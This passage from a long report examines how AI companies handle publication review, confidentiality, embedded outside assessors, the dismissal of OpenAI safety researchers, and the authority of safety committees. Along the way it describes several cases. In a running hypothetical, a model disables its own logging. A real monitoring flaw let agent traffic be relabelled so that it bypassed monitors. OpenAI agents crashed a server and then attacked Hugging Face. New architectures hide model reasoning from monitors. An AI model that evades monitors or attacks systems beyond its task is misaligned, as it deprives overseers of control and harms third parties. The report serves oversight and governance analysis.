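The dispute is hard to settle because neither side's evidence directly rebuts the other's. OpenAI could publish more research overall while refusing more unfavourable work. But the public allegations do not include an example of a finished paper that it refused, and a team can drift towards flattering topics without anyone rejecting its work. Cunningham himself co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his profile at METR, the evaluation organisation he later joined. Critics have cited an OpenAI report on the same subject as an example of self-promotion.

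Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said when he left in 2024 that the constraints on what he could publish had become "too much" for him. He thought it reasonable for companies to restrict some publications and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But he said so many people now reviewed the company's work from different angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important.

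### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

The most detailed allegations that a company controlled which questions its researchers asked concern research on Meta's virtual reality headsets, not its AI models. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had tightened its control of research after 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal findings about harm to teenagers.

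Meta required researchers on sensitive subjects to share their plans, data and reports with an assigned legal partner at every stage, according to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). One of Sattizahn's surveys found that 44 percent of users had experienced harm in virtual reality in the previous three weeks. The harm included rudeness, but 14 percent reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn said Meta told him to present the harm as an industry-wide problem and removed questions about psychological harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said Meta ordered him to erase evidence that adults had solicited children in Germany for sex acts.

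Savage studied whether the software on Meta's VR headsets was safe for children. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she wrote that she couldn't say what share of young users came to harm in VR, because Meta had not allowed her to do the research. She said a lawyer told her what she could and couldn't study, and that she felt she would risk her job by pressing the matter. She also said the company avoided collecting data on underage users because the law would have required it to remove the ones it knew about.

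In a letter to Meta, a group of senators (U.S. Senate, 2025) cites documents supplied by whistleblowers as evidence of a "Social Issues Protocol," which required extra review of research on subjects such as bullying and suicide. The senators also cite a document for the "regulatory concerns" that Meta's lawyers reportedly gave as a reason for refusing studies. But they cite only whistleblowers' declarations for the claim that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

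Meta called the claims "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025). It said it had never imposed a "blanket prohibition" on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being. Those approvals are good evidence against a total ban, but Savage and Sattizahn mainly alleged that Meta blocked particular questions, which it could have done while approving all of those studies.

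When a senator at the hearing asked Savage how many young users encounter sexual content or abuse, she said the prevalence was "extremely high" and estimated that any child in a social space would come across something very inappropriate. Meta could reasonably question her estimate because it was based on experience rather than a representative survey. If her account is right, though, the company had stopped her from getting a better figure.

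### Telling legitimate secrecy from protection of reputation

Publication review can prevent harm. If the researcher's paper included instructions that would let anyone make the model disable its monitoring, reviewers should probably remove them, or at least delay publication until engineers had fixed the fault. They should also remove customers' private data and may remove training methods that competitors could copy. None of these reasons normally justifies hiding that the fault exists.

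Legal risk is a harder case because readers could not tell why a lawyer cut a claim. If an engineer writes that a model violates copyright, a lawyer may want to cut the claim because the engineer is wrong about the law, or because the engineer is right and someone could sue.

Additional evidence could help distinguish a good reason from an excuse:

| Company's reported action | Possible legitimate reason | Evidence that would support it |
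|---|---|---|
| Google changed "dangers" to "risks" | The authors had overstated their results | Reviewers also toned down exaggerated good news |
| Google told authors to retract a paper | The paper contained serious errors | Google had offered to publish a corrected version |
| DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers | Competitors could copy the methods | Papers that only reported faults came out sooner |
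| Meta removed questions about psychological harm | The questions might distress participants | Meta studied the same harm in a safer way |

The best evidence of whether reviewers suppress unfavourable results would be a complete record of proposals, drafts, reviewers' comments and final papers. If reviewers approved 90 percent of papers with favourable results but only 60 percent of those with unfavourable ones, they might be protecting the company's reputation. But papers about faults are also more likely to contain dangerous details, so an auditor would have to compare papers that posed similar security and privacy risks. The record would also have to include proposals that researchers withdrew after an informal chat with a manager, which are easy to leave out.

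### When companies publish bad news about their own models

Companies do publish unfavourable findings. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the year before Gebru left. In August 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its flawed training environments and invited criticism.

These examples show that companies publish some embarrassing results, but not whether they withhold others, or how many. A company may also choose to publish the results that harm it least, such as faults it has already fixed or that journalists were about to report. Some bad news can serve a company's interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Amodei may be sincere,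 but his warnings don't show whether Anthropic would publish a finding that hurt its sales and helped none of its policy goals.

A disclosure is stronger evidence of openness if the fault is serious, the company hasn't fixed it and nobody outside knows about it. A promise to publish, made before the results are known, is stronger evidence still. If, before the researcher ran the logging tests, the company had agreed to publish the results, it would have had to release the figure whether it was 0 or 15 percent.

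## Confidentiality rules and contact with outside evaluators

If the company won't let the researcher publish her paper, an outsider working in its office could still learn about the logging fault. Suppose the company hosts an embedded assessor and gives him a desk, a company laptop and permission to read transcripts. He arrived last week and doesn't know that the model can switch off its own logging, which monitor should have detected this, or whom to ask. The researcher knows all this, but the company's confidentiality rules determine whether she may tell him.

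The company writes the confidentiality rules, chooses who may talk to the assessor and judges whether an employee has broken the rules. Every business with trade secrets does much the same, but here the company is also the subject of the assessment, so executives control the conversations that might reveal a fault they would rather the assessor didn't find. Even without a ban on mentioning the fault, cautious employees will say nothing if the rules are vague enough.

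### Why outside assessors need insiders

In March 2026, Anthropic let one METR staff member spend three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The monitors covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitors.

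METR called the problem "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody could have found it by testing the finished model from outside, because the fault was in the company's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents' calls unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

An assessor can learn a lot from code and documents, but employees know which documents are out of date and which alarms everyone ignores. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

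Employees may also tell an onsite assessor about concerns they haven't raised with management. Charnock and colleagues mention this as one way an assessor might come across sensitive information. It is also a dissent channel for a researcher whose manager has dismissed her evidence, because the assessor doesn't report to the executives who promised a launch date.

### Access to the Hugging Face inquiry

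In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate the agents' behaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the investigation's scope sometimes caused friction inside the company. OpenAI said Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't view its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

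OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical point of contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, as a contractor to help read the logs. The three investigators originally had two days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They used the extra visits partly to address weaknesses in earlier drafts of their report and asked for a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first supplied.

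The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand."

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It evidently didn't use that power to hide the main findings, because the report METR published in August alarmed people across the industry. But readers had to trust OpenAI not to redact too much, and the investigators had to trust that it had given them the important records. Korbak was in a position to help with the second problem because he knew what else the company had.

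### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Much of their work concerned chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor models this way. Wang had also signed a July 2026 letter, covered in a later section, in which AI company staff called for slower development.

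That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing new architectures that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such architectures. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing it.

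On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki publicly called the reporting "confused." Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. Its security team questioned employees including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the three had set their messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

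Greenblatt denies giving The Information confidential material. All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### The reasons for the dismissals

The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing about what information they had mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and the *Journal* article contain most of the competing statements:

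| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment about Signal |
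| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the inbox nearly a year earlier. If the access was not a problem, as OpenAI says, the public still doesn't know what she did wrong.

OpenAI says it dismissed all three for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information," not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publicly giving details. An employer may have good reasons to keep such details private, including protecting sensitive information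 and the privacy of the people it dismissed. But Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could do without making them public.

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to host outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are," as Zvi quotes the letter. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended the dismissals on X the next morning.

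OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, and an unnamed research leader had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with them. Zvi points out that OpenAI would have endorsed them whether or not it meant to follow them. Clear written rules on outside contact would be better evidence of its intentions, because employees could hold the company to them.

### How strong the public evidence is

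The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak says using them is a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people knew enough about Astra's design to leak it, and one of them did. If the leaker certainly used disappearing messages and half the innocent people did too, finding them on someone's phone would raise the probability that they were the leaker from 0.5 percent to about 1 percent. Contact with the suspected leaker would raise it further, but Korbak's job required contact with Greenblatt, and Balesni says he had permission.

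Even if the researchers leaked nothing, OpenAI had grounds to discipline them if it had told them to use only Slack and they used Signal anyway. A company can reasonably require staff who discuss secret systems with outsiders to keep a record, and the researchers' Signal settings deleted the record that could have cleared them. Whether OpenAI clearly told them to use only Slack is one of the main facts that aren't public.

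It is also hard to tell whether the company used the rule as a pretext. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI while they worked at OpenAI. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did and very happy that it allowed him to say so. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from the same people, which counts against the claim that it dismissed them simply for speaking out. But they had also pressed for more outside access and against a type of design that OpenAI was reported to be using, and public complaints were less of a burden to the company than either of those demands.

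Comparing the three with other staff would help test the charge of pretext. The security team questioned other people in the leak investigation, and some of them may also have used Signal for work. The charge would be much stronger if OpenAI kept employees who had done the same things but hadn't pressed for outside access, and weaker if it dismissed those employees too or if the three had done something worse that they haven't disclosed. Neither side has published anything that settles this.

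The chilling effect doesn't depend on the answer. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who knows only that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR over how he communicated with METR can't tell which conversations are safe. The phone inspections add another worry, since anyone who has texted a lawyer or a regulator may not want company investigators to look at their phone. A later section covers what the law offers workers in this position.

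### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher over an alleged leak. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, disputed the allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had removed sensitive details first, and that OpenAI had objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already made that timeline public.

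Aschenbrenner had also criticised OpenAI's security, warning internally in 2023 that the Chinese authorities might gain access to its technology, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which cites Reuters. He says he later shared a security memo with board members, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

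Both accounts could be partly true. Sharing an internal document without approval can break a company's rules even if the document is harmless, and a manager who already finds an employee troublesome may punish the breach more severely. As in Balesni's case, the employee believed he had removed the secrets, but the company decided what counted as secret.

The cases differ in how much OpenAI explained. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which document was the problem, so outsiders can at least argue about whether a planning date is a secret. Zvi thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse. If so, the company had an incentive to say less next time, even though a specific explanation better helps colleagues avoid the same mistake.

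### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors with ongoing access, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising assessors "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The arrangements the two companies made that autumn differ a good deal, both from each other and from what Charnock and colleagues recommended on 21 September:

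| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" access to offices, tools and internal systems for METR | Selected models, records and staff, but no internal Slack | The same as staff who do similar risk work |
| Excluded subjects | Categories that include model architectures | For Apollo Research, whatever OpenAI withholds because of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Only what the company has a specific reason to refuse |
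| Redaction | By Amodei's terms, sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential or non-public information | A narrow right, with the assessor stating whether cuts affect the conclusions |
| Payment | No terms in the *Journal*'s account | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | None that depends on the findings |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's commitment | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo | Continuous |

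Anthropic's October agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's pilots in most respects. Anthropic told employees that they should share information with METR apart from the listed exceptions, so an employee who is unsure can assume by default that a conversation is allowed. But one of the exceptions, model architectures, is close to the subject that most worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers. If an Anthropic engineer believed that a new design would hide the model's reasoning, she could presumably show METR the effects but not explain the design that caused them.

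On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first group of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any extra access it requests. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn about a fault it finds in one of them. Transluce will give a complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

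METR's assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed, though METR can set its own priorities within the run. METR had also said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot, which OpenAI disclosed in October.

Apollo Research will have more time for its assessment than the Hugging Face investigators had. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 weeks of work, compared with fewer than four for the Hugging Face inquiry.

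The independence of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least certain. OpenAI's own researchers are the primary audience for its work, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, rules out significant business between assessors and the companies they assess. If OpenAI pays Goodfire for its work, the arrangement may not meet that condition.

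OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has agreed to discuss a second assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027.

### Employees who want to talk to an assessor

The terms on conversations with staff matter most for internal dissent. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

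Suppose the researcher who found the logging fault isn't on the approved list. She can't tell Apollo about it privately, because the company has to know about the conversation before it can lead to anything. If her manager has already dismissed her concern, she may decide that going to Apollo would look like escalating against him. An approved list doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the company chooses who is on it and may leave out the staff with the most to complain about.

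Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. But Apollo may be unable to independently establish a fault that only one employee has seen, especially if OpenAI decides which records Apollo can examine.

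Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors more ways to press a concern. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the findings, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As these arrangements mature, the most serious cases would go to a government agency if all the steps inside the company had failed. Individual assessors could report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities, and neither the developer nor their own organisation could retaliate against them. The contract would exempt these reports from confidentiality.

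OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly follows this model. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and can go to the committee directly if that isn't enough. The public summary of the agreement includes neither a route to a government agency nor a whistleblowing exception, though the full contract may contain both. The summary also leaves out whether OpenAI could end the pilot early. An assessor who could lose access at any time might hesitate to press an awkward question, or might put it off until the pilot is nearly over.

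The proposal would protect an assessor who reports a danger but offers no similar protection to the employee who told the assessor about it. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, all of them employees, ten days after the paper appeared. Wang has since said she worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on."

### The case for strict secrecy

AI companies face spies and thieves. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of planting an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives. According to court documents cited by Mediafax, he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia and was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him. These are allegations, but a company that learned of such conduct would have good reason to tighten its rules for everyone.

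Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board, including that too many employees could see internal technical material. Much of the company's code was in a shared repository where staff could read about projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems. But if a secret leaks that hundreds of people could see, all of them are suspects, and those who openly talk to outsiders are the easiest to find.

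Competition is another reason. A new architecture may be worth billions of dollars, and a competitor could benefit from a description short enough to fit in a text message. An assessor who works at several companies might accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, assessors could pose less risk in some respects than employees, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

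Secrecy can also serve safety by keeping risky designs from spreading to other labs, as well as by keeping dangerous details from attackers. After The Information's story about Astra, Pachocki said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a design makes models both more capable and harder to understand, publishing it could spread the problem that Balesni and Korbak wanted to prevent. This is a strong argument against publishing an architecture, but a much weaker one against describing it to two vetted assessors who can't take notes home.

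### Rules that protect secrets and authorised contact

Good written rules would allow employees to talk to an outside assessor about safety by default, then list the exceptions with examples. An exception for "sensitive information" is too vague, because nearly everything at a frontier developer is sensitive to someone. An employee can follow a rule that permits sharing transcripts, test results and monitoring failures but prohibits sharing training code or a description of the architecture.

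Some exceptions can be partial. In American patent cases, outside experts inspect a company's source code on secured computers in a lawyer's office. They take no copies, and a log records each inspection. Under similar conditions, an AI company could let one or two assessors examine the part of an architecture that affects monitoring.

The rules should also name the approved ways to communicate. If the company bans Signal or disappearing messages, it should say so before the assessment begins and provide an alternative that works equally well. A channel that managers can read would protect secrets but discourage candour. The assessor's organisation could instead keep the messages and release them only if someone independent of management finds specific evidence of a leak. This arrangement would have given OpenAI's investigators a record to check and the researchers a way to prove what they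 had sent.

Staff who aren't on the approved list need a way to report safety concerns to the assessor in confidence. The assessor could then investigate without revealing who raised the concern. The company would lose some control, and an employee might accidentally reveal a secret, but the secret would usually go no further because the assessor has already passed the company's screening and signed its confidentiality agreement.

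If the company thinks an employee has broken the rules, someone who had no part in negotiating the assessor's access should decide the case. The employee should receive a written reason specific enough to respond to, such as "On 4 August you sent an outside researcher a description of the model's architecture", which doesn't repeat the secret itself. The company could still dismiss someone who deliberately passed on protected material, but a person whose job is to talk to assessors should ordinarily get a correction or a warning for an honest mistake.

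Employees would still need quick answers about borderline cases, especially just before a launch. A company could promise a decision within one working day and allow the conversation to go ahead if it misses the deadline, except on the listed secrets. The researcher could then show the assessor her transcripts and tell him which monitor had failed, but she would know not to explain how the architecture made the fault possible.

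## Safety committees, boards and the power to stop a release

Suppose the assessor confirms that the model switches off its own logging, and the researcher's finding reaches the company's safety review body a week before the next version launches. Whether the launch stops now depends on what that body has the power to do, and on how much its members rely on the executives who want to launch. Five questions bring out most of that reliance:

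- Who appoints and removes its members?
- Who pays them?
- Who supplies their evidence?
- Who can overrule them?
- Who can rewrite the standard they apply?

A single weakness can undermine an otherwise well-designed safety committee. A committee of outside experts with a firm veto, for example, is of little use if it sees only management's summary of the tests, or if management can raise the threshold for what counts as dangerous a week before launch.

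### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews each major launch. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend launching, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

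OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster." This sensibly prevents the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, but it also means the group can only advise.

OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The researcher could use the summary to find out whether her 15 percent figure reached the group.

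It might not matter much if it did. The framework covers "severe harm," meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards in a separate category for further research. Staff have to address that tendency in their case for the model's safety only if the model also reaches "High" or "Critical" in one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI's strongest models probably meet this condition, because the company had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber. With a weaker model, the group would have no formal duty to consider the logging fault before recommending a launch.

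### The board's Safety and Security Committee

A board committee has the stronger power at OpenAI. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for certain conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wanted to keep the company's financial interests from diluting its safety mission, according to Delaware News (2025).

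Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and has, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is below the company's risk thresholds, so it could stop the launch over the logging fault regardless of what the Preparedness Framework requires. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend that board's meetings and receives its safety information. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not its stockholders' profits. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

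Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, the computer science professor who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed other models and that the company had not pushed back.

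Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that nobody has published when or why the committee acted. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept.

The committee's weak point is its access to independent evidence. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they have their own staff to examine the company's work. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety." If the directors take the same view, they will mostly read what the company sends them. But the California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and research access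 it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. So the committee could apparently demand engineers to rerun the logging tests.

Personal and financial ties are harder to remove. When the campaign published its report in early September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two directors who had joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, so if halting a release cut the company's value by 1 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion. By comparison, it had planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first year of large-scale grants. Directors making a safety decision would know about that potential loss, though they may not weigh it.

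A few days later Paul Christiano, who is unlikely to defer to management on technical questions, joined the committee. He helped develop a standard method for training language models while he worked at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to study how to keep AI under human control. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI would probably not have chosen him if it wanted a docile committee. If he sits only on the nonprofit's board, he is also the second such director OpenAI promised to have by late October 2026. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results," but outsiders mostly cannot verify the committee's decisions.

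### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to train or release. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was Responsible Scaling Officer in late 2025, is presumably a large shareholder. Colleagues would find it hard to pressure a founder, which helps if he wants to stop a launch but doesn't help an employee who thinks the founders themselves are wrong.

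The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management. As Anthropic described it in 2023, its trustees own no shares in the company, choose their own successors and elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. But they don't review models. If they think the company is taking too much risk, their main remedy is to change who sits on the board, which is much too slow to stop a launch a week away. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. These terms predate Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026.

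At Google DeepMind, executives run the review councils. In April 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who worked on responsibility, led the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects. King also co-wrote *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the company's current rules on severe risks. An employee who thinks those rules are too weak would be complaining to one of the people who announced them, although people who help write rules usually know best how to apply them.

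| Body | Who appoints it | Financial ties | Evidence | Who can overrule it | Who can rewrite its standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Company employment | Staff reports, sometimes outside experts | The chief executive | Leadership, with the group's advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit owns OpenAI shares | Mostly the company | Presumably the nonprofit's full board | Leadership sets the thresholds, but the committee can go beyond them |
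| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Company employment, and shares in Kaplan's case | Company staff | The chief executive shares the decision | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Trustees own no shares | Mostly the company | A stockholder supermajority can change its powers | It applies no release standard |
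| Google DeepMind's councils | The company | Company employment | Company staff | Unclear | The company |

The Anthropic rows describe the 2023 and 2025 terms, and the Google DeepMind row describes the 2025 arrangement. The uncertainty over who can overrule Google DeepMind's councils is typical. In the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Unless a company has written down whether an executive may overrule a committee, employees can't tell whether an executive who did so acted properly.

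### Launching before the review finishes

A safety review also can't stop a release if the company doesn't wait for the result. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. That year Microsoft tested an early version of what became GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were then on OpenAI's board. McCauley learned of the test when an employee pulled her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to the *New Yorker* investigation that Zvi quotes. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored."

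When *The New York Times* reported on the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. A review board loses most of its value if the team that wants to launch can decide that a launch doesn't need review. This is true even though a small trial is less dangerous than a worldwide launch and Microsoft's engineers may not have thought of the test as a release.

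McCauley learned of the test from a chance conversation with an employee, after the formal briefings had failed to inform her of it. Nobody can rely on such conversations, since the employee had to recognise a director, catch her alone and decide the risk was worth taking.

Companies now also use their most capable models internally, sometimes long before the public can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment and warn that a company could keep its most advanced systems in-house, perhaps without ever releasing them. A committee that examines models just before release would never see those systems. Stix and colleagues propose a technical team to monitor internal use and a separate board to oversee it. Mikita Balesni co-wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI.

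OpenAI's framework covers some internal systems, including agents much more capable than earlier ones, but the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 came long before any release. Not For Private Gain's report reconstructs them from OpenAI's account. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required." On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face that weekend.

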